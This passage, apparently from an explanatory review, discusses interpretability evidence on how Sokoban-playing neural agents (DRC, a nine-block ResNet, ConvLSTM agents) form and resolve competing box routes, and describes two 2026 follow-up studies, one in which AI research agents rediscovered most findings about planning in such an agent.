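In the DRC examples, a new picture of the board might have helped to resolve the clash. The ResNet resolves it while processing a single picture, before the agent has moved, so this network, at least, doesn't need a new one. The ResNet example doesn't show whether one route suppresses the other.

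Another of the four levels involves one box, in the upper right. The network first plans to push it up and then left to the nearest target, but this is impossible, and the network later seems to abandon the route. This looks like replacement, though the probe could have missed a weaker second route, and the network doesn't reach a working plan by the tenth block.

The nine-block ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained solves 59.4% of medium levels and is better at Sokoban than DRC(1,1). A probe that reads all the ResNet's layers reached an F1 of 84.5%, while the best single-layer probe reached 63.9%. The researchers infer that different layers probably compute different parts of the plan. If so, two incompatible pieces of a route in different layers would be hard to interpret, because the network might never combine them into two complete alternative routes.

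Nobody has traced competition or backtracking through the weights of a ResNet. A ConvLSTM layer uses the same weights at every tick, so one set of connections between directions can act repeatedly until one route wins. A ResNet would have to learn such connections separately in each block that needs them. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that ResNets, transformers and other designs may learn a different algorithm from the one they found.

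### Follow-up studies in 2026

Two studies from late 2026 also examine plans in Sokoban agents, but neither adds evidence about rival routes. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained ConvLSTM agents that, like DRC(9,1), make one pass through their layers per move. They used Bush and colleagues' method to compare the plans of a two-layer agent and a four-layer agent. The four-layer agent's plan was more complete at first, but the two-layer agent's caught up over the next few moves, and the two agents performed almost equally well.

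This supports the view that recurrent agents build their plans over several moves, and that extra moves can make up for fewer layers. But the probe reads the player's path, not the routes of the boxes. Anokhin and colleagues also set its threshold so that about 93% of the arrows it showed were correct. This makes it easier to tell whether a plan is becoming more complete, because wrong arrows can't account for much of the growth. But the threshold also hides most of any route that the agent considers and then rejects.

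The other study, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it plans. The research agents had no access to the web or to Bush and colleagues' results. The researchers divided the original paper into 11 findings, and the research agents rediscovered an average of 8.33 of them over three runs. They did best at finding readable plans and less well at explaining how plans form or at steering the Sokoban agent.

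The AI agents didn't find that routes grow from both boxes and targets. This is hardly evidence against it, since they often struggled to explain how a plan forms even when they could read it. Their successes help confirm that other investigators can find plans in such a network with little guidance, but they aren't a fully independent replication because Stephen Chung is an author of both papers.

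No study published by December 2026 appears to have repeated the two-route experiment on another Sokoban agent or measured how often one box has two active routes on ordinary levels.
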